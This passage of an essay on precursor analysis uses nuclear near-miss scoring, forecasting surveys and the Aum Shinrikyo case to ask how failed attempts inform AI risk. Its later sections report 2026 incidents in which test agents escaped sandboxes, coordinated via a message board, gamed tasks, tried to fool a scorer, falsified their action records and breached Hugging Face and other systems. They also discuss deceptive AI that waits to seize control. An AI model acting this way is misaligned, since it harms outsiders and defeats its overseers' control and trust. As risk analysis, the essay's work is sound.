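The analysts start with a risk model of the plant, which lists the combinations of failures that could damage the core and the probability of each failure. The NRC develops standard models for this purpose, Reyes told its commissioners in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. The analysts mark whatever failed in the real event as failed, leave everything else at its normal failure rate, and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too.

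In a simplified example with invented figures, a nuclear plant loses its outside electricity supply, and one of its two backup diesel generators doesn't start. The other generator fails 1 time in 50. If it does, a steam-driven pump can still cool the core, and that pump fails 1 time in 100. The chance of core damage, given the power loss and the first generator's failure, is therefore 1 in 5,000. The NRC calls this figure the conditional core damage probability.

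In some precursors, a safeguard is out of action for a while but no emergency occurs that would have required it. For these cases, NRC staff calculate how much the fault increased the probability of core damage while it lasted. The NRC's list for 2024 consists largely of such cases. One is a diesel generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York State that leaked oil because a gasket failed, with a listed duration of 195 days. If a fault like that added 10 in a million to the yearly risk of core damage (an invented figure), 195 days of it would add about 5 in a million.

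An event counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The threshold may be higher than 1 in a million for emergencies. Their result must also exceed the same plant's result for a common but serious kind of shutdown, in which the plant loses its normal cooling but all safety equipment works. This rule lets analysts spend their time on the worse events.

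Few events come near the upper threshold. The NRC recorded 138 precursors in one ten-year period, and the last significant one it had recorded dated from 2002. That year, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the pressure. The plant also had other faults that could have hampered emergency cooling if the lining had burst.

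The lining held and nobody was hurt, so a count of accidents would not distinguish Davis-Besse in 2002 from a plant that had no problems that year. The precursor score does, and it also distinguishes Davis-Besse from the leaking generator, which a count of near misses would not. The NRC still scores events this way, and released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June.

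### Why the scores don't add up to a forecast

The risk analysts Vicki Bier and Ali Mosleh warned in *The analysis of accident precursors and near misses* (1990) against adding together the probabilities assigned to individual close calls. If those 138 precursors had averaged 1 in 100,000 each, the sum would be about 1 in 700, which could be mistaken for the chance of a core damage accident during the decade.

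A sum of this kind leaves out how the events ended. Suppose an analyst gives each of 20 failed transfers a 50 per cent chance of having succeeded. The total is ten expected harms, yet none occurred. If the 50 per cent figure had been right, the chance of 20 failures in a row would have been about one in a million. The analyst should conclude that the figure was much too high, but adding up the scores uses it unchanged for all 20 events. In the terms of the worked example, the analyst has updated the rate of attempts but not the chance of success.

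Analysts can also easily count the same evidence twice. When a generator fails, they list the failure as an event and also use it to estimate how often generators fail, which raises the score of every other event in which a generator was the last safeguard. The list can also understate the risk, because it omits events that scored below the threshold and events that nobody noticed.

The individual scores are still useful for ranking events and deciding which to investigate, and a regulator can use them to see whether the worst events are becoming more common. Their sum can serve as a rough expected number of accidents if the scores are small, well founded and independent.

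For AI, the scores themselves are less reliable. A nuclear analyst can look up how often a given type of pump fails. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that nobody can break a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates. Developers also keep changing their models, and a model, unlike a pump, can find its way around a safeguard and fail in ways no analyst had diagrammed.

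Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend estimating probabilities in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and writing down the assumptions behind each one. This avoids false precision, but the bands soon become very wide. If an analyst thinks each of 20 blocked transfers had between a 1 in 100 and a 1 in 10 chance of ending in harm, the expected number of harms is between 0.2 and 2. That range is high enough to show that the blocked transfers deserve attention, but too wide to establish whether a harm was likely.

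### Why people react differently to the same event

In the worked example, two companies started with an estimate of 0.05 and saw the same failed attempt. One raised its estimate to 0.061, while the other lowered its estimate to 0.034 because it had already expected attempts. Neither made a mistake. Arguments about AI incidents often have this form. Someone who thought AI agents would never try to escape learns a lot from a failed attempt, while someone who expected attempts may be reassured that the barrier held.

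The more likely someone thought an event was, the less it can raise their estimate of risk. If they gave it a 50 per cent chance, its happening can at most double the probability they give to a later catastrophe. The estimate doubles if the event occurs in every future that ends in catastrophe, because its happening then rules out half the total probability without ruling out any of those futures. If they gave the event a 1 per cent chance, their estimate can rise up to a hundredfold.

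The Forecasting Research Institute, which tests methods of prediction, measured such reactions in April and May 2023. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week debate between 11 people who were sceptical about extreme risks from AI and 11 who were concerned about them. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. The groups debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Rosenberg and Karger later published the work in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

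The participants also estimated the probability of catastrophe if certain events happened by 2030. Some of these were warning shots, events short of catastrophe that people take as evidence that a catastrophe is possible. The sceptics' estimate was 0.25 per cent if a single disaster killed more than 10,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage within three days. This result is sometimes misreported as showing that even a series of AI disasters killing 100,000 people would raise their estimate only from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent.

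In the question about a series, two disasters had to occur within three years of each other. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or cost $1 billion, and the second had to kill at least 100,000 or cost $10 billion. Participants answered once in about ten minutes and again after about an hour's work. The table gives each group's median and the likelihood ratio implied by the forecasts, which is the factor by which the event would multiply the odds of catastrophe, starting from 0.10 and 25 per cent.

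| Event by 2030 | Sceptics | Factor | Concerned | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disaster, ten-minute forecast | 0.25% | 2.5 | 32% | 1.4 |
| Two escalating disasters, ten-minute forecast | 0.32% | 3.2 | 37% | 1.8 |
| Two escalating disasters, one-hour forecast | 1.3% | 13 | 17% | 0.6 |
| Evaluators find that AI models can copy themselves, gain resources and evade shutdown, one-hour forecast | 1.0% | 10 | 25% | 1.0 |

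With more time to think, the sceptics said that two disasters would multiply the odds by 13, about four times as much as in their quick forecasts. The concerned group changed direction, and its median fell below the starting point, so imagining that AI had killed 100,000 people left many of them less worried. Most participants seem to have imagined the whole world in which the event happens, including how governments would respond. The factors therefore reflect predictions about politics as well as what a disaster would reveal about the technology.

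The figures are also medians from groups of 11, so a factor in the table may not match what any single participant believed. They date from just after the release of GPT-4, before anyone had seen the agents of 2026. One estimate moved from 3.2 to 13 when people spent an extra 50 minutes on it, so it isn't a reliable constant to use elsewhere.

Nobody asked the participants about a failed attempt. The closest case is in the last row of the table, where evaluators discover a dangerous ability and nobody has to be hurt. This finding mattered to the sceptics nearly as much as two disasters did. In the ten-minute version of the question, their median was 0.25 per cent, the same as for a disaster with 10,000 deaths. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated, which can happen without harm. This is some of the best support for taking harmless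 incidents seriously, although it rests on very few people.

One sceptic resisted even this, arguing that the models might barely pass such a test, that the ability need not lead to harm, and that people would respond by strengthening their safeguards. Some of the concerned group made a similar point about safeguards, and said they would be less worried if evaluators were good enough to catch the problem by 2030. The researchers also acknowledge that people may interpret the question differently. Someone who expects dangerous AI may picture an agent fighting off attempts to shut it down, while a sceptic may picture a model that meets the criteria on a technicality. Part of their disagreement about how to react would then come from imagining different events.

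### Silence as evidence

The question about evaluators did more than any other to bring the two groups together, but unexpectedly, their estimates would move closer if evaluators found nothing. In the researchers' example of a typical pair, a sceptic put the risk at 0.2 per cent and a concerned participant put it at 22.9 per cent. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the sceptic's estimate would barely change and the concerned participant's would rise to 30.5 per cent, widening the gap from about 23 percentage points to 30. If evaluators found nothing by 2030, the concerned participant's estimate would drop to 19.4 per cent and the gap would shrink to about 19 points.

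The two thought that finding nothing was the more likely result. Years without the alarming discovery would narrow their disagreement, whereas the discovery would widen it. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap, but only by about 5 per cent. As in the worked example, it's a mistake to update on incidents and ignore the periods without them.

It is reasonable for these updates to be small when an incident is evidence about only one route to catastrophe. Suppose that stolen passwords account for 5 per cent of someone's estimate of catastrophic risk from AI. A failed transfer that doubles their estimate for that route should then raise the total by only 5 per cent, for example from 0.10 to 0.105 per cent. The incident could still reasonably lead a company to rebuild its network, even if it hardly changes anyone's view of human extinction. The total should change more only if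 the incident is also evidence about other routes, for instance if it shows that the model tends to ignore its operator's limits whatever it is doing.

### Which events would be most informative?

The same institute tried to find out which events forecasters would learn the most from. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), researchers interviewed 24 people, nearly all of them experts on AI or extreme risks, and turned their suggestions into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

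McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much a forecaster should learn from its answer on average, as a percentage of what the forecaster would learn from knowing for certain whether extinction will happen. A question about a shocking but very unlikely event therefore scores low. One question, about something close to a contained incident, was whether by 2050 developers will have to try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system because it has sought power, for example by hacking, copying itself or taking control of a bank account. It scored 1.59 per cent, compared with 0.28 per cent for the best of the popular AI questions that the researchers took from public forecasting sites.

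A question about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response scored highest, at 6.34 per cent. The response is also a safety barrier, and the forecasters apparently wanted to know whether it would work. An investigation of a failed attempt can provide a little of this information, because it covers what people did once they noticed the attempt as well as what the agent did.

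More recent surveys haven't repeated the question about warning shots. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* survey asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. The survey did not ask how such an event would change their estimates of a catastrophe, but the limit described above still applies. Learning only that the event had happened by 2050 could multiply the median expert's probability of a catastrophe in the same period by at most 1.6, and that of a member of the public at 35 per cent by at most 2.9. An event in 2027 could move experts further, since it would come earlier than most of them expect.

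The experts' estimates also depended heavily on how fast AI improves. Their median probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity by 2100 was 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. An incident that reveals unexpected ability might therefore matter mainly as evidence about the speed of progress, even if the attempt failed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard of weekly forecasts of catastrophic risks by several leading AI models. Comparing the forecasts from just before and just after a real incident may soon make it possible to measure directly how much the incident changed estimates, at least for AI forecasters. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But conditional forecasts,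 which estimate how one event would change the chances of another, come first on Alexander's list of what remains to be tested.

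## When is a failed attempt a poor guide to future risk?

The calculations for the invented company are reliable only if its agent's past attempts are a fair sample of future ones. The agent must stay the same and try whether or not it is likely to succeed, each attempt must be a separate piece of evidence, and the company must notice every attempt. Otherwise, a failed attempt can make the risk look lower or higher than it is.

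### When the next attempt is more skilful

A failure caused by incompetence is weak evidence about a more competent successor. Suppose an agent attempts an unauthorized file transfer once in 1,000 runs and gets the address right only once in 50 attempts. Ignoring other barriers, files get out once in 50,000 runs. The company then switches to a new model that attempts transfers just as often but gets the address right half the time, so files get out once in 2,000 runs. Using the old failure rate would underestimate the risk by a factor of 25. Old data could also overestimate the risk, because a better model may follow its instructions more closely and attempt fewer transfers.

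The best-known historical case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that ran the most extensive biological weapons programme known outside a government. In the early 1990s it repeatedly released material that it hoped would kill many people in and around Tokyo, but it apparently harmed nobody, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. One member fell into a vat of the supposed toxin and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning, according to the think tank CNAS (2011).

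Aum had millions of dollars, and the head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology. The complete failure of such a group might make the task seem close to impossible. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, drew a similar conclusion and decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like Aum waste their time.

Others think better help would have changed the result. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a similar group with AI assistance could do far more damage. Peter Bergen, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point in September 2026, takes Aum's record as evidence that the barriers used to be high, and expects AI and synthetic biology to lower them. Bleek blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that future groups may be less inept.

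The main reply is that Aum lacked more than information. Bleek emphasises tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing something rather than reading about it. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, adds that sound scientific judgement is difficult in a paranoid, fantasy-prone and sometimes violent organisation. An AI adviser would not have fixed this problem. Bleek also thinks that if the cult had solved one problem, others would probably have stopped it.

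Suppose a group has to overcome four independent obstacles, each of which stops nine groups in ten. One group in 10,000 succeeds. If AI advice removes one obstacle entirely, one in 1,000 succeeds. The risk has risen tenfold, but almost every attempt still fails, so the change would be hard to detect from a continuing run of failures.

Recent experiments give some support to the reply. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks of laboratory work, with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Only 5.2 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The people with AI probably got further through the intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied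 the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a very different result for computer-based work, where novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. AI therefore seems to supply knowledge more readily than practical skill, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI can already provide some kinds of tacit knowledge.

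The laboratory result, itself a record of failures, may soon be out of date. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR. Comparing older and newer studies doesn't settle how much the models have improved either. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) contrasts 2024 work by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, which found no significant improvement in attack planning, with a December 2025 RAND study, which found that models could guide users through the technical work. The two studies used different methods and measured different outcomes.

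Aum's failed biological attacks were strong evidence that the cult would keep trying to kill people, but poor evidence about its chances with a different weapon. It turned to the nerve agent sarin, and its attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed 20 people, according to CNAS. Bleek argues that the lack of consequences for the cult's earlier actions had emboldened it.

### When the attacker can choose its moment

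An agent or attacker that can judge its chances may try only when it is likely to succeed. Suppose an agent gets 1,000 opportunities to send files out, and only 10 would work. An agent that always tries will fail 990 times and succeed 10 times. An agent that can tell which opportunities will work will try only those 10 and never fail. Both do the same harm, but the second produces no failed attempts to warn its operator.

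A lack of failures can therefore make a selective agent look safer than it is. The likelihood ratio of a period without attempts is close to 1, because a dangerous agent waiting for a good opportunity would make almost as few attempts as a harmless one. The long periods without attempts that reassured the invented company would be very weak evidence about whether such an agent is safe.

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger applied this idea to advanced AI in a forum post, *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*. "Takeoff" is the transition to AI far more powerful than today's, and homogeneity is how similar the AI systems in use at that time are to one another. Hubinger expects them to be very similar, because training the first advanced system will cost so much that most organisations will run copies of it or imitate it closely. If that system has hidden goals of its own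 that its developers miss during training, the copies will share them. They could wait for the best moment and act together, so people might have no chance to correct the problem after the first visible failure of control.

A critic in the comments objected that this would require a sudden jump in ability, from AI systems that can barely deceive anyone to systems that can coordinate a takeover. Another commenter replied that no jump was necessary, because taking over, deceiving people and judging whether a takeover would work are separate abilities that could all improve gradually. If AI systems become good at deception and at judging their chances before they are able to take over, they will avoid hopeless attempts, and the first serious attempt will probably succeed.

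The critic answered that AI systems, like humans, would have reasons to deceive people long before they could take over the world. An AI might trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money. Some might also act too early because they expect their developers to replace them. Hubinger thought this pressure would be weaker if the replacement was likely to share the old system's goals. Another objection was that developers may train many specialised systems in different ways. Any one of these could fail visibly and make people suspicious of the rest, and their differences would make it harder for them to coordinate.

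The chance of seeing an early failure depends heavily on whether AI systems make their mistakes independently. Suppose each of 1,000 systems has a 1 per cent chance of badly overestimating its prospects and acting too soon. If their judgements are independent, about ten will do so, and the chance that none will is about 1 in 23,000. If all 1,000 are copies that judge the situation identically, there is a 99 per cent chance of no early failure. Real copies fall in between, because they work on different tasks with different information.

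The participants also meant different things by "warning". One meant events in which somebody died or a company lost millions of dollars, while the critic would count a laboratory discovery if it persuaded experts. Hubinger agreed that similarity between systems would not make it harder to catch a deceptive model during training. The prediction that there will be no warning is therefore much stronger for failed takeovers than for smaller failures or test results.

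The escapes from test environments in 2026 show that some current agents take unauthorised actions without waiting for an ideal opportunity. This supports the critic's expectation that weaker systems will fail visibly. It is less reassuring about a later system that judges its chances better, because the clumsy attempts would stop whether developers had removed the tendency to take unauthorised actions or the agent had learned to wait for a better opportunity.

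### When the failure looks ridiculous

Even if weaker systems fail first, people may not take the failures seriously. The writer Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because nothing terrible has happened yet, the event will look amateurish or even endearing, like a small child threatening to kill someone. People who say they will worry about AI once there is a warning shot are therefore saying only that they will worry once something convinces them to.

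Gwern's main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. The threats were funny because Sydney could not carry them out, and people made jokes and songs about them. Microsoft treated them as a bug to patch. Gwern compares this with the Cold War, when people could treat every nuclear near miss as further proof that the danger was exaggerated, since no war had followed.

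The argument is right that an event can be called a warning shot only if people take it as one. But their reaction doesn't change the likelihood ratio, so it doesn't change the event's value as evidence.

People can also avoid the circularity by stating in advance what would change their minds and by how much. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate did this when they estimated how risky AI would be if evaluators found certain dangerous abilities in it. They might still discount such a discovery, but they would have to explain why it did not match their own description.

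Not every harmless failure looks amateurish. The airline crew that narrowly missed the mountain near Dulles were professionals. An agent that gets past its operator's filter and is stopped only by another company's software has shown considerable skill. Gwern's description fits best when an attempt fails because of the system's own weakness, as with the mistyped address.

We can laugh at a small child's threat because nearly all children grow into normal adults. Nobody has similar grounds for confidence about an AI model's successors, so we may underestimate the risk if we dismiss a model's clumsy threat.

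Assuming that every clumsy threat will become a competent one would overestimate the risk, though. Gwern reports that Sydney-like personas kept appearing in later models, most strikingly in a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 without the extra training that turns a model into an assistant. But Gwern attributes this to the models having been trained on online text about Sydney. They may have been imitating a famous character, which is weaker evidence of danger than the same hostility developing independently in each model.

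### When twenty failures have one cause

Repeated failures can be weak evidence that a barrier works, because they may all have tested the same thing. Suppose the invented company starts with its original estimates for a new agent. Over the next 1,000 runs, 20 copies try to send files out, and the filter blocks them all. If the company counts these as 20 independent failures, its estimate of an attempt's chance of success falls from one half to 1 in 22.

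Now suppose every copy used the same method, and the filter recognises it. The 20 attempts then amount to only one test of the filter, so the estimated chance that an attempt succeeds should fall only to 1 in 3. All 20 still count towards how often the agent tries, and its next attempt may use a different method. The expected rate of harm is therefore about 0.64 per 1,000 runs. If the company treated the failures as independent, it would estimate 0.087, about a seventh of that rate.

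The attempts may also share a cause. If one badly worded task prompted all 20, they are evidence about that task, and counting them separately would exaggerate how often the agent will try something similar elsewhere. Treating the whole episode as one attempt and one failure gives an estimate of 0.061. Estimates from the same log can therefore differ tenfold, and the company has to find out why the agent tried and why it failed before choosing between them.

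Most sets of events are neither identical nor fully independent. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of how much information they provide. If each pair of 20 observations has a correlation of r, together they provide about as much information about an average as 20 ÷ (1 + 19r) independent observations. That is about seven if the correlation is 0.1 and about two if it is 0.5. When thousands of copies of one model are in use, even a large number of incidents may therefore provide little evidence.

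### When nobody noticed the attempt

Japan's authorities did not notice Aum's biological attacks in 1990. Bleek recounts that during a later attack, neighbours complained about a smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Before then, an analyst with access to every official record would have found little sign that the cult was attempting biological attacks.

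Unnoticed attempts make the count too low, and their effect on the apparent success rate depends on how many of them succeeded. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 10 succeed. If the company notices 81 of the 90 failures but only 2 of the successes, the success rate in its records will be 2.4 per cent instead of 10 per cent. This could easily happen when an agent tries to copy files secretly, because a blocked transfer sets off an alarm while a successful one looks like ordinary traffic.

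Now suppose successes cause obvious damage, so the company notices all 10, but it notices only 9 of the failures. The apparent success rate is then 53 per cent. Records of violent attacks may have this bias, because a bomb that explodes attracts more attention than one abandoned in a garage. Companies may also keep quiet about attempts they did notice, so outsiders may know of even fewer.

### When someone has repaired the system

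A company that discovers a gap in its filter will normally close it. Counting the failure that exposed the gap without adjustment will then usually overestimate the risk, because the system has changed. Suppose 10 of every 100 attempts used to get through the filter, 9 of them through that gap. Closing it would reduce the success rate to 1 per cent if the agent's behaviour stayed the same.

But an agent may look for another route. If it does so whenever it finds the gap closed, and a third of those second tries work, 4 of every 100 attempts will still succeed. The repair has helped, but much less than the company would think if it assumed the agent would behave as before. To measure the repair's effect, the company would have to run the agent again and look for new kinds of attempt as well as the old one.

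A pause after an intervention can mislead in the same way. In the autumn of 1990, Japanese police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological weapons facilities, then started the biological programme again in 1992. The police had interrupted a weapons programme without knowing it existed. The pause was evidence of the cult's caution, but not evidence that it had abandoned the programme.

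### When the test differs from ordinary use

Developers sometimes test a model with its safeguards off to see what it could do if somebody got around them. Such a test can overstate the harm that ordinary users could cause. If a model gives dangerous help in 40 of 100 such tests, and the safeguards stop 9 in 10 of those answers in ordinary use, the public version would give dangerous help in 4 of 100. But the rate of 40 in 100 still applies to an attacker who can disable the safeguards.

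The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used models without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, which should have made the AI more helpful than a public version. But the participants were beginners at using AI as well as at biology, which may have made it less helpful. METR notes that 40 per cent of them never uploaded an image, although pictures might have helped the models to diagnose problems. Outsiders may also take months to develop tools that get more out of a model. METR concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect.

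Zhang provides evidence that failed attempts can lead us to underestimate future risk, at least on computer-based tasks. AI models working alone often did better than novices working with AI, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Safeguards may also make less difference than developers hope, since 89.6 per cent of the participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the safeguards.

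Telling an agent that it is in a simulation creates similar uncertainty about its propensity to misbehave. The agent may try to break into a computer because it believes nothing real is at stake, so the test would exaggerate how often it would do so in ordinary work. The test would make the agent look too safe if it behaved unusually well because it inferred that somebody was watching. The agent might also disbelieve what the testers tell it.

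Suppose an agent attempts a break-in in 10 of 200 runs in which testers tell it that the target is simulated. The testers can repeat the runs without that statement, changing nothing else and containing them just as securely. If the agent makes only one attempt in the second set, the first figure probably overstates its ordinary propensity by a wide margin, but if it makes 20, the first figure is too low. Without the second set, the testers would not know which way to correct the first.

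### Questions to ask about a past failure

An analyst will rarely be able to correct for all these problems precisely. Where an answer is uncertain, it is better to calculate the risk under each plausible answer than to choose one silently, as the range from 0.061 to 0.64 for the 20 blocked transfers illustrates. Before treating a past failure as evidence about the next attempt, the analyst should ask:

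- Will the same model, with the same tools, make the next attempt? If people are involved, will they have the same skills and help?
- What stopped the attempt, and would it also stop someone who had learned from the failure?
- Could the agent or attacker judge its chances, and did it have any reason to act before it was ready?
- How many different methods and causes lie behind the recorded failures?
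- Which attempts would the monitoring have missed, and would those have been mostly successes or mostly failures?
- What did people change afterwards, and how much experience do they have with the changed system?
- If the failure happened in a test, has anyone repeated it with the safeguards on, or without telling the model that it was in a simulation?
- Did anyone write down beforehand what result would change their estimate, and does this event match it?

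## What do the AI incidents of 2026 reveal about risk?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. That year, Anthropic, Google and Meta also found that their models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. The Hugging Face case is the most useful for judging near misses, because smaller events of the same kind had been happening at OpenAI for two months beforehand.

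### Two months of precursors

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack software through one specified weakness. They worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI did not intend them to reach the internet or each other, but it let them fetch software packages from a shared server inside its network, and they got out through that server.

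In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes these earlier events:

- On 8 May, an agent in a training run needed files from the internet, which it could not reach. It tried to compromise the package server to get them, and failed.
- On 12 May, another agent left a note on the server asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the server into a message board.
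- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the server.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.
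- On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the server crashed it. The next day, responders found the administrator-level break-in, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

OpenAI fixed the flaw and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had regained internet access and built a new message board.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them with the other agents. Over the next three days, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, collected more credentials, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's code. The change never went live, but if it had, it could have spread the damage to the company's users.

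Willison recounts that Hugging Face itself detected the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI's investigation began on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, with an alert about separate activity inside its own network. Staff connected the two events on 20 July.

The 8 May event was a failed attempt. Several later events would count as control incidents under the definition US agencies published in October, because the AI agents had overcome limits OpenAI had set. A count of serious harms to outsiders would still have been zero on 5 July.

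### What could a precursor analysis have concluded on 5 July?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp the significance of the agents' communication.

They repaired the flaw that the agents had used. An analyst following the nuclear regulators' method would also have listed every barrier between the agents and an outside victim, and marked those that had already failed. By 5 July, the agents had overcome the internet restriction, the server's access controls and the separation between agents. Monitoring had worked on 27 June, but the response had failed. The only remaining barriers were the agents' own restraint and the defences of whichever organisation they might attack. OpenAI did not control those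 defences and had little reason to rely on the agents' restraint.

The analyst would then have had to judge how much the repair helped. Suppose that, to cause a breach after the restart, the agents had to find a new way out, choose to attack an outsider and get past that outsider's defences. An analyst who saw the server flaw as a one-off might have put the chance of a new way out at 1 in 20. If the chances of the other two steps were 1 in 5 and 1 in 10, the chance of a breach would be 1 in 1,000. An analyst who also knew about the internet access in May would have seen that agents had already beaten the server's restrictions in two different ways, and might have put the chance of a new way out at 1 in 2. The chance of a breach would then be 1 in 100.

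These figures are invented, but they illustrate how the people deciding on the restart could have underestimated the risk tenfold because one team's observation had not reached them.

This was harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI searched old records after the breach, so an analyst on 5 July would not have had the complete list above. But people inside the company had seen the signs in late May, the alert in June and the break-in found on 5 July, and those three were enough to show a pattern, though not to identify the victim. To do that, the analyst would also have needed to know that agents in unrelated work had twice used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May.

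The analyst could reasonably have concluded that these agents look for a way out when they can't finish a task, and tend to find one. The repair did not change this tendency. During the weeks when the first message board and the internet access were available, OpenAI had even trained the agents that later rebuilt the board. A small, closely watched run would have been an easy way to test the repair, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents instead.

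### What did METR and Redwood Research find?

Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings and focuses on 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

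The exact number of agents launched is secret. The 700 that joined the attack were 3.5 per cent of the total if 20,000 were launched, and 0.8 per cent if 90,000 were. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part. Whether an agent joined therefore seems to have depended heavily on whether it had already been in contact with the others. Because the 700 participants were influencing one another, they are much weaker evidence than 700 independent decisions would be.

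Most of the agents that went looking for help had an impossible task. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent), and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon got the answers by cheating. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained that way, so they began looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

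That search led them to Hugging Face, where they mainly hoped to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions to their tasks. The accounts are compatible. An AI classified 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had, and the attack gained them nothing.

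METR found that the agents knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. OpenAI describes a few agents that refused, and one that hesitated to harm an outsider but went ahead when another agent told it to. The models therefore had some restraint, but pressure from other agents could overcome it.

At least 20 per cent of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent falsified it at least once. The cases METR found were small experiments, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. But human investigators rely on the same records, and METR could not rule out having missed subtler falsification.

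The attack may have ended partly by luck. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at once. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably shut them down. If the shutdown had nothing to do with the attack, it limited the attack only by accident. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

OpenAI set the period that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published version. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of which closely matched ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, covering just over 90 per cent of the activity on the main board. They had to rely on agents running on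 GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, for much of the reading, and they warn that its summaries may have been too charitable. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which would matter most to a risk analyst.

### Anthropic's four test incidents

Anthropic began checking its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), appeared on 30 July, and the company found a fourth incident in August. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected, so these models, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not have to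 break out.

In its later assessment, Anthropic describes what each model did:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
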